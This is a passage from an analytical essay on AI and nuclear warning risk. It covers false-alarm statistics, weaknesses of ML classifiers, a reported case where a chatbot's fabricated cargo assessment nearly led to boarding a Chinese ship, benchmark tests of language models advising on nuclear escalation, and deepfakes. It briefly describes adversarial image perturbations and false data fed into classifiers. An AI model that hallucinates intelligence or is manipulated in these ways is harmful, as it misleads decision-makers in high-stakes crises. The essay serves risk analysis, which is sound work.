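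Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more missiles with faint or unusual signals, but it also raises alerts for harmless objects with the same scores, so there are more false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effects. Better sensors or a better classifier can reduce the overlap between the scores of missiles and harmless objects, but while any overlap remains, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

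The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. The Space Force gets 1,200 false tracks for each real event, evidently because it would rather accept false readings than miss a launch. A policy of launching on warning strengthens that preference, while a country that planned to ride out a first strike could set a higher threshold.

Greater sensitivity can have the same effect as a lower threshold. Stengel told C4ISRNET that as sensors become more sensitive, they produce more false tracks. SciTec claims that its software can detect "more and stealthier threats sooner", but without a false alarm rate, we cannot tell whether the software has become better at telling missiles from other things or only reports more of both.

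### An illustrative calculation

If attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate sensor can give alarms that are nearly always false. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much an alarm should change an officer's estimate of the chance of an attack. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose that in a given hour the chance of an attack is 1 in a million, which comes to a little under 1 percent a year. A sensor catches 99 percent of attacks. In an hour without an attack, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm, so there is about one false alarm every 14 months. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

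P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

In this example, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 1 percent, because false alarms are about a hundred times as common as detected attacks. Over 100 million hours, the sensor would catch 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

If a second sensor is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but their false alarms would coincide only about once. When the two agree, the chance of an attack is therefore about 99 percent, even though an alarm from either one alone is weak evidence. Dual phenomenology relies on this arithmetic, but requiring both sensors to agree means missing about two attacks in a hundred instead of one.

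The result depends heavily on the two sensors' errors being independent. Suppose that a shared fault makes 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second. That adds about 100 cases in which both sensors are wrong together, so when they agree, the chance of an attack is only about 49 percent. Officers who assumed the errors were independent would still be almost certain of an attack. The fault would be easy to overlook, because 99 percent of the first sensor's false alarms would still not appear on the second.

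If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given hour to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from one sensor means about a 91 percent chance of attack.

| Situation | Real alarms in 100 million hours | False alarms in 100 million hours | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, one sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Quiet period, two independent sensors agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Quiet period, two sensors agree but share a fault | 98 | 101 | 49% |
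| Crisis, one sensor | 99,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

The sensor works no better in the crisis than in the quiet period, and it gives false alarms just as often. Only the base rate has changed, and people estimate it by judging the other side's intentions. If they wrongly believe a rival is preparing to attack, they will still read the alarm as a 91 percent chance of attack when they should put it at about 1 percent.

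### How machine learning can fail

Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so a classifier cannot learn from records of one. Engineers have to use other kinds of launches, and even those are scarce. The Space Force's figures imply only about five real events a month. If the 100,000 tracks in its study had the same mix, about 83 were real. A classifier that caught all 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate is rough, because Sodders does not give the mix and the engineers may well have included more real tracks. Testing on single launches, however many, would also not show how the software handled hundreds at once.

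Simulations can fill the gap in training data, and DIU favors bidders that can generate or use synthetic data. But software trained on simulated attacks also learns the assumptions built into them about how an enemy would fight. It could also too readily classify another simulation as a real attack. It would probably have rated the test data that appeared on NORAD's live displays in 1979 as very likely to be an attack.

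The error rate from a test also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and American missile warning satellites are changing quickly. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its oldest warning constellation and is preparing to field new ones. Space Operations Command expects FORGE to handle data from the existing SBIRS satellites and from new satellites in several kinds of orbit, including low ones. A rocket seen from a low orbit crosses the image differently from one seen from 36,000 kilometers up, so old records are an imperfect guide to the new data. The Space Force will have to test the software again for each new sensor, and there is no public evidence that it has ignored this problem.

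Stengel said that developers would add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as countries introduced them, so a new weapon would exist for some time before the software had examples of it. DIU also favors bidders who can retrain their models continuously. This would shorten the delay, but each retraining produces a slightly different classifier, and the previous version's test results no longer strictly apply.

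Unfamiliar conditions also cause errors in fixed-rule software, as the alarms of 1960 and 1983 showed, but engineers can trace those errors more easily. With a large learned model, they may be able to see only that the score was high, and retraining the model on the new case does not guarantee that it will handle the next unfamiliar one.

An adversary might create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Researchers have shown many times that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even when a person would see nothing odd. Attackers might also feed false data into the system, as bidt warns. A nuclear-armed state would have more reason to disguise a real attack as something harmless than to fake one. A third party that wanted a war between two others would have a motive to fake an attack, but it would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once or break into the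 software that combines their data.

Confidence scores can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive the system. A score of 0.99 means that a track has a 99 percent chance of being real only if the classifier is calibrated, so that 99 out of 100 tracks with that score are real. Engineers commonly make up for a shortage of real tracks by training a classifier on equal numbers of real and false ones. A score of 0.99 may be accurate for that collection, but in daily work, with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the same score would mean a chance of only about 8 percent unless the engineers corrected for the difference. They can check this correction for ordinary launches, which are on record, but not for nuclear attacks.

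DIU's requirements deal with part of this problem. Bidders must provide confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, and must document their models and test data for the government. But DIU lists the ability to validate a model against representative operational cases only as a feature that would set a bidder apart. It also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. This may be loose wording, but an accurate confidence score should often be low when the data are poor.

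Merging sensor data with intelligence reports can also lead an officer to count a crisis twice, because the software's score may already reflect it. In the illustrative example, the software might correctly give a 91 percent chance of attack during a crisis. If the officer thought this figure came from the sensors alone and made the same adjustment for the crisis again, the estimate would rise to 99.99 percent. The record of data sources that DIU requires could prevent this error, provided someone has time to read it.

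The most serious danger for nuclear warning is probably common-mode failure. Infrared satellites and radars observe different things, but shared software can make their errors coincide in several ways:

- Both may run the same component, so that one faulty update affects them together.
- Their classifiers may learn from the same simulations and have the same blind spots.
- A satellite detection may prompt the radar's software to look for a missile in one part of the sky and to accept weaker evidence there.
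- A program that merges the data may make one sensor's error look like agreement between two.

American satellite and radar warning systems already share an organization and a supplier. According to Space Operations Command, a single unit, Mission Delta 4, operates three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. SciTec, which wrote the satellite processing software, also won a $94 million contract in August 2026 to create a common design for upgrading ground-based radars, according to its parent company, Firefly Aerospace (2026). This doesn't mean that the satellite and radar systems share code. A careful supplier could keep the code separate, and the government owns the FORGE architecture and can inspect it. But that separation now depends partly on choices inside one company, whereas before it was more or less automatic because different people built the different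 machines.

Joint false alarms would be too rare for engineers to confirm this separation by waiting for them. In the illustrative example, the shared fault would produce one about every 114 years, and independent sensors would produce one about every 11,400 years. Engineers therefore have to establish independence from the design, by tracing what code, training data and updates the two systems share. Crews also need a way to see each sensor's data without the merging software, which is how officers caught the NORAD errors of 1979 and 1980.

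### The case for machine learning

A fair comparison sets machine learning against the present system, in which crews sort through thousands of false tracks a month and any fixed threshold also makes errors. Of the benefits claimed for AI in missile warning, better discrimination has the strongest evidence, because it is the only one backed by a published test, the Space Force's study. The project's own team reported the results in an article celebrating a prize, but the study used a large number of tracks, and a reduction of 80 percent is too big to dismiss.

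In the illustrative example, removing 80 percent of the false alarms without missing any attacks would raise the chance that a single alarm was real from 1 percent to about 5 percent, which is still too low to act on. The larger benefit would be fewer occasions for a mistake. Sagan worried that a false alarm might coincide with a crisis, and the better software would cut the chance of at least one false alarm during a two-week crisis from about 3.3 percent to about 0.7 percent. Unlike most proposals for reducing nuclear risk, improving the software would not need an adversary's cooperation.

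The software would be less certain to remove the alarms that matter most. A classifier might have rejected the moon echoes or the reflected sunlight if its training had included similar cases. It would not have helped with the two NORAD failures, in which the sensors were working correctly. It also would not have screened out the Norwegian rocket, which was a real rocket.

Agahi describes two other uses of AI that might help with such cases. The first is comparing the infrared signature of a launch with those of known missiles, which might show that a rocket was not of a type that carries warheads. Agahi accepts, however, that identifying a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context. The second is monitoring the sensors for unusual patterns that suggest a fault. This might have shortened the alarm of June 1980, although a simple written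 rule could also have flagged the random numbers. The realistic simulation of 1979 would have been harder to detect. Both uses are plausible, but no results from a missile warning system have been published for either.

Faster processing could also give people more time to decide. Blair's schedule allows about three minutes between the first satellite data and the crews' report. If software saved two of those minutes, the president could have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. The radars would not detect the missiles any sooner, because the time of detection depends on the missiles' path, so a false alarm that only the radars could disprove might last almost as long as before.

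The extra minutes are also useful only if people spend them checking. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer of Space Systems Command, has said its AI strategy aims for faster and more accurate decisions, but an organization that decides faster may use up the time it has saved. Crews have disbelieved their machines before, so bidt's claim that staff under such deadlines "can only believe what the machine delivers" is too general. No published test shows whether AI gives warning crews more time to think in practice.

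Sankaran thought the American warning system was already so advanced that AI might bring only incremental gains in speed and quality. Sankaran saw more value in an algorithm, trained on past false alerts and failures, that would generate arguments that an alarm was false when everyone was under great pressure to believe it. This would make doubt a regular part of the process instead of leaving it to depend on having an officer like Petrov on duty.

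The proposal has no test data behind it. Training the algorithm would be difficult because, although there are plenty of routine false tracks to train it on, experienced officers have taken very few false alarms seriously, and those had different causes that engineers have mostly corrected. An algorithm that always found reasons for doubt would be useless, since officers would learn to ignore it. To be useful, the algorithm would have to produce strong reasons for doubt much more often when an alarm was false than when it was real.

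Suppose, again for illustration, that the algorithm made a strong case that the warning was false in 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real attacks. During the crisis in the earlier example, a strong case would lower the chance of attack from 91 percent to about 52 percent, which could persuade a president to wait. But if the algorithm found no strong case, the chance would rise to about 99 percent. A tool meant to encourage restraint would then strengthen the argument for launching, and it would do so wrongly in one false alarm out of ten.

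These figures also assume that the algorithm's errors are independent of the sensors' errors. If the algorithm used the same data and software as the original warning, it would often be wrong when the sensors were. Sankaran wanted it to examine an alert from more than a technical perspective, which would mean using information about the other side's forces and politics. The algorithm would then depend less on the sensors, but false intelligence reports could mislead it.

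## False intelligence reports written by AI

AI can also write false intelligence reports, and one nearly led to military action. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the U.S. military prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. The operation was conventional, and nobody thought a nuclear attack was under way. AI is not publicly known to have caused a false warning of one. But a false report about a rival's missiles could reach officers in the same way, and they would then interpret the next sensor alarm with that report in mind.

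### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A report had circulated across the military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, wrote the report using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.

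Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

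The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to four sources in a CNN story partly reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said that military planes were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

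Retellings have already changed some details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the problem. This looks like a misreading of CNN's text, in which the analyst wrote the report. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Chinese-language Global Times (环球时报), says the supposed components were going to Iran. That would explain the urgency, but Ynet mentions no destination.

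Parts of the evidence are thin. All of CNN's sources were unnamed, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) noted the same day that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch had not responded to CNN's questions. After the story appeared, the Pentagon said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence and to integrating new technology responsibly (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). This commitment is compatible with CNN's account, since officials did check the report in the end. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own account of the episode.

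Four people agreed on the outline, so something close to this probably happened. Only one of them said the report "almost started a war", so that claim is weaker. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. For that, the boarding would have had to escalate into a fight, then a war, then a nuclear war, and leaders on both sides would have had chances to stop along the way. Biddle more convincingly complains that the story got far less attention than speculation about rogue AI.

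In a similar case in 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks and ended peacefully when an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. Armed troops boarding a ship during a war would have been more dangerous, but a war with China was not the most likely result.

The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI. 环球时报 reported that many Chinese internet users accused the U.S. military of blaming AI for its own old weaknesses, citing the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. They have a point, because the analyst chose to trust the chatbot and others chose to trust the analyst. It is unknown whether the same analyst would have read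 the manifest correctly without the chatbot, but AI clearly reduced the work needed to produce a finished report.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone in Washington contacted Beijing while the operation was being prepared. American officials caught their own side's error, as they did with the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the outcome was not due to diplomacy.

### How the error gained authority

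A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on its training and any documents it has been given. Having the right documents makes errors less common, but models still hallucinate because nothing in this process guarantees that each statement matches a document. The real manifest is secret, but it could have listed vacuum pumps, for example, which have many civilian uses and are also used to enrich uranium. If it did, and the chatbot's other documents discussed weapons programs, a sentence linking the pumps to those programs would be a likely continuation, whether or not the link was real.

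Human analysts also make connections that the evidence does not support, but they can usually point to the document that suggested the idea, and a colleague can argue about it. When a user asks a chatbot for its reasons, it generates more text, which may not match what produced the conclusion.

The error probably first gained credibility because the report combined open and secret sources. Readers give extra weight to a conclusion that rests on intercepted communications. In this case the intercepts might have supported only a minor detail, such as the ship's route, while the claim about the cargo had no source. Readers of the finished text could not have told which claims the intercepts supported without seeing the original sources, and secrecy limits how many people can see them.

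The second use of AI, for the formatting, may have done more harm than the first. Ynet describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They have had good reason to, because somebody used to have to choose the sources, decide how confidently to word the conclusion and write it all out. That gave the writer several chances to notice problems, such as the fact that the manifest in this case did not mention nuclear components. AI can produce a report in the same format without any of that work. It can also remove expressions of doubt. If the wording in the first answer is that the cargo "may be consistent with" nuclear use, a tool that rewrites it as a short summary may leave out the "may." Nobody has said publicly whether that happened here.

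In June 1980, a faulty computer chip at NORAD caused false warnings of a missile attack, but the numbers of missiles displayed were random, which made the error recognizable. A language model's errors are harder to spot because they are fluently written and fit the subject.

The people who read the report as it circulated were far from the analyst and apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved. The preparations then made the report seem even more credible. An officer who joined the operation late would have seen aircraft taking off and could reasonably have assumed that someone had already checked the intelligence.

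The most important missing fact is what made officials look again. If the rules require a review of the evidence before troops board a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though late. If officials looked again only because one officer happened to be curious, the outcome was partly luck, and the disagreement between Tertrais and Sagan over the Cold War alarms applies here too.

### A false report about missiles

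In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are in a dispute over an island, and an analyst in one of them asks a chatbot about a base for the other side's mobile missiles. The chatbot finds social media posts showing military trucks on a road, a commercial satellite image of empty shelters and an intercepted order to move. The missile brigade there is leaving for its yearly exercise, but the chatbot concludes that the brigade is dispersing to wartime positions. The analyst then uses AI to write this conclusion up as a standard report.

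The report now counts as strategic warning, and it could become more convincing over the next few days in two ways. A second analyst might put a similar question to a tool that searches the same database. The first report would be among the sources, so the second would seem to confirm the first. The state might also raise the alert level of its own forces. If the rival saw this, it could actually disperse its missiles, and satellites would then produce evidence for a report that was false when the analyst sent it.

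Then a satellite gives a false alarm. In the earlier illustrative example, one such alarm in a quiet period meant a 1 percent chance of attack. Suppose the officers believe that reports of dispersal are 100 times as likely just before an attack as at other times. After the alarm and one report, they would put the chance of attack at about 50 percent. If they took the second report for independent confirmation, they would put it at 99 percent.

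Now suppose that AI tools have made false reports of dispersal ten times as common as the officers think. One report is then only 10 times as likely before an attack as at other times, and the copy adds no evidence, so the probability of an attack is about 9 percent. The officers are nearly certain of an attack because they underestimate how often the tools are wrong and have counted one report twice.

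The numbers are invented, and several things would make such an outcome less likely. Reports about nuclear forces attract specialists from more than one agency, and there might be days to look at the original images. Officers would still want the radar data to match the satellite data, and they might ask the rival what its trucks were doing. But extra time does not help if everyone assumes the checking has been done. A claim about nuclear weapons components should also have attracted specialists, yet officials checked it only when planes were in the air.

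The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the general danger as false confidence in the information that shapes how leaders understand events. It also argues that governments' agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions has drawn attention away from this problem. Humans stay in control throughout the hypothetical case.

Something like this may already have happened in secret. The Soviet alarm of 1983 did not become public until the 1990s, and unnamed sources revealed the ship episode only months after it happened. The lack of a known case is therefore only modest evidence that none has occurred.

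### How far the tools have spread

American intelligence agencies adopted generative AI early but were wary of it. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that they thought it should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend." This is sensible advice, but a small group of specialists can keep following it more easily than a large organization where nearly everyone has the tool.

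In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which is meant to make the military "AI-first." According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon promised in a memo announcing the strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels." Schuler adds that the plans include decision support for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Nobody has publicly linked the ship report to GenAI.mil or shown that the strategy led to it.

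Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China. This argument is serious because intelligence agencies collect far more than people can read, and a tool that finds a real sign of attack in that material could be very valuable. Analysts also make an error when they miss something they had no time to read, though such errors rarely make the news.

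The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make people responsible for using judgment. But Schuler, summarizing CNN's reporting, writes that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and follow different safety procedures, so an officer who receives a report from another command cannot know what checks, if any, it has passed.

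Government software is not necessarily reliable. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools may not be very different from commercial ones. Some are presumably good, but no error rate appears to be public for tools that combine open and classified intelligence. The rate matters a great deal at this scale. If 1 percent of three million people produced one AI-assisted report a day, and one report in 10,000 contained a serious false claim, there would be three such claims every day. Most would be harmless because nobody would act on them.

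Other states and groups are building similar tools. Schuler reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an Iran-linked user who was building software to track American naval forces from public information. Such software could be wrong about American ships, just as the analyst's chatbot was wrong about a Chinese one. Americans would have little chance of finding the error before someone acted on it.

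### Tests of nuclear advice

Researchers have published more about how language models advise on nuclear crises than about how often they misread intelligence. The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

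In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM), and almost all of these recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude never did.

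Whether 8 or 23 percent is too high depends on the scenarios, and the researchers did not ask human experts the same questions. Averaged across models, the nuclear options came up in 31 percent of responses when North Korea was making the decision and about 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot determine from their study design whether this difference is bias or reflects real differences in what these states threaten to do.

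The inconsistent answers are more troubling. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once would not see this. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8^5). Someone who already favored a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

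Consistency is not enough either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, with all five runs agreeing on 72 percent of the escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 percent.

Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike made nuclear recommendations significantly more common in only three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Even this small effect matters for false warnings, because a false report of an incoming attack would add this sort of sentence to the question.

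Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, simulated crises in which language models led opposing states over many turns. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models' behavior fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. A threat was more likely to make the other side escalate than give in. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

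The two results may differ because a model that answers one question does not face an opponent's reply, whereas in Payne's simulations each side's threats gave the other a reason to escalate. A real crisis is more like the simulations in this respect. But in the simulations, models played the leaders and no people could overrule them, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have or want such an arrangement.

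Both projects tested the advice models give about a situation described to them. The models did not have to judge whether the description was true, which is where the analyst's chatbot failed. A request for more information would often be the best response to a false alarm, but the benchmark's fixed options did not include one, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, although the alternatives the models proposed mostly resembled the existing options.

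A more relevant test would give a model a large set of real documents, some irrelevant and some misleading, and count how often its report contained a claim that none of them supported. A second model would then rewrite the report, to see how many expressions of doubt remained. The Pentagon may have run such tests on its own tools, but no results appear to be public.

### What might prevent the next one

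The obvious remedy is to trace each important claim to its raw source before anyone acts on it. In the ship's case, checking the manifest for the components would probably have stopped the report at the start, and officials seem to have eventually stopped it in roughly this way. Software can help by linking every claim to a document, but a link shows only that the document exists. A person still has to read the document and judge whether it supports the claim, and may not have clearance to see it. If the document is another AI-assisted report, its sources have to be checked too.

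Checking also takes up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save. Shen Yi, a specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) that AI attracts the military because it shortens analysis and speeds up decisions, but that it becomes dangerous when speed takes precedence over verification. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in making the Pentagon look careless, but the argument is sound because a command that adopted AI to work faster will be tempted to skip the checking.

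A command may also have too few qualified people to follow a rule that one of them must check every target or cargo. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes the remark in its account of a set of targets that included a school. But Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the jobs.

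Labeling AI-written text would take less work. The officers who received the ship report would have known from the start to treat it with care. But if most reports involve AI, readers would learn very little from a label, since the same one would apply whether a model corrected the grammar or identified the cargo. A more useful label would state what the AI did and which claims no person has checked. Even that label could be lost when someone copied a paragraph into another document, and readers under pressure may not act on it.

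Analysts could also put the same question to a model several times, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for testing. If the chatbot had identified the cargo differently on each run, the analyst would have had good reason to doubt its answers. Repeating a question takes almost no effort, but it only catches errors that change between runs. If the model makes the same error every time, the matching answers could leave the analyst more confident in it.

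*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative the day before CNN's story, makes the broadest proposal, a new round of fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s. Isabelle Williams, its author, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review would at least bring the two groups together.

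Reviews have worked best on equipment that stays the same for years. A language model may be replaced several times between reviews, so reviewers would have to examine how a command approves and tests new models rather than any one model. They would also have to decide which systems to cover. Special Operations Command is not part of the nuclear forces, so a review limited to those forces would not have examined the chatbot its analyst used. The Arms Control Association wants governments to examine conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence systems as well. That would cover the chatbot but make the review far larger.

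Each country would also review only its own systems. A false report in Moscow or Beijing that American bombers were preparing to attack could be just as dangerous as a false report in Washington, and American reviewers would not find it.

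## Fabricated images, voices and messages

Nobody meant to deceive anyone in the case of the Chinese ship, but people can also fabricate evidence, and a fabrication can reach a leader without passing through a sensor or an analyst. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. They have fooled broadcasters and many ordinary people, but no public record shows that one has led a state to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. It would be very hard to convince a well-equipped military of a missile attack with a deepfake alone. The more realistic danger is that a deepfake makes a doubtful alarm from a real sensor look convincing.

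### How a fake could reach a leader

Dumbacher (2025) writes in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that when the American system detects a threat, officials try to verify it with unclassified as well as classified sources. They may check foreign leaders' recent statements and look for accounts from the ground on social media and in foreign news. A fake posted that day could then turn up while they were looking for confirmation.

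A leader can also come across a fake directly. Dumbacher points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. Such a video reaches the leader without going through the chain of command, so no officer gets the chance to mark it as doubtful. A leader could also see a fake on television if hackers broke into a station or journalists broadcast it in the belief that it was real.

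Impostors can also contact officials directly. In June 2025 someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers. Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, asks what would happen if an impostor targeted officials with access to nuclear controls. NTI (2025), a study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security among the new risks.

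Live video no longer proves identity either. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The question seemed out of character, so Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

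### Who has been fooled

The best-known case of a false story leading to a nuclear threat involved no AI. In December 2016, a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed the story and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) calls this a thinly veiled threat. Israel's defense ministry said within about a day that the story was false. The website had attributed the Israeli threat to a man who had left office as Israel's defense minister seven months earlier, so a quick search would have exposed the story as false.

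In this case the accused government corrected the false belief, which did not happen in any of the five Cold War and post-Cold War alarms. Israel had to do so publicly because it has no diplomatic relations with Pakistan. But no forces are known to have moved, and the day that the correction took would have been far too long if Asif had believed that missiles were in the air.

Later fakes used AI but did less to alarm governments:

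- On March 16, 2022, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell soldiers to lay down their weapons. The head looked too large for the body and the voice was wrong. Zelensky answered with a real video the same day, and the government had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier.
- On May 22, 2023, an image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through an account posing as Bloomberg News. An Indian television channel reported it as real, and the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3 percent for a few minutes. The local fire department denied the explosion that morning.
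- On June 5, 2023, hacked radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine carried a false address by Vladimir Putin, declaring martial law in the border regions and a general mobilization. One radio station lost control of its broadcast for a little under 40 minutes. The Kremlin said that there had been no such speech.

Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict could now generate realistic audio, video and text of the other side's leaders. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, for example, a deepfake of a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets drew about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. The investigative group Bellingcat matched the picture to footage of a 2024 press conference.

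During the same fighting, people online also falsely claimed that an Indian strike had caused a radiation leak at Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site with a nuclear history, and circulated a forged safety bulletin as evidence. An Indian air marshal denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. It is not clear whether anyone used AI to write the bulletin. A Pakistani commander who believed the story might have concluded that India was trying to destroy Pakistan's arsenal, but commanders at Kirana Hills could presumably see that the site was intact.

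The volume of fakes has grown since then. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reports about 130,000 views in two weeks for deepfakes in which two legislators seemed to call for surrender. View counts do not show how many people believed a video, and they are even weaker evidence of whether an official acted on it.

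Governments also fabricate evidence. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarizes an argument by the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. The best-known piece of false evidence was cruder than a deepfake. The Russian foreign ministry published a photograph of supposed bomb material, which Slovenia's government recognized as an old picture of smoke detectors from its own waste agency.

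Most of these fakes failed quickly because someone could contradict them. Zelensky could appear on camera, and anyone near the Pentagon could look at it. A missile in flight has no such witnesses. These are only the fakes that someone exposed, so they probably make fakes in general look easier to catch than they are.

### Videos against sensors

Military officers can check a suspected deepfake against their own sensors, which send data over protected links. A video on social media cannot make a satellite detect heat or a radar detect a warhead. An officer who saw a clip of missiles leaving their silos would ask whether satellites had detected the launch. If they had not, the clip would be very weak evidence.

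The earlier example of a sensor that caught 99 percent of attacks, when the chance of an attack in a given hour was 1 in a million, shows the strength and limits of this answer. Suppose a fake video shows an enemy leader announcing a strike, and officers think such a video is 20 times as likely to appear just before an attack as at other times. The table gives the chance of attack they would then estimate, including when they see more than one video and wrongly treat each as independent evidence.

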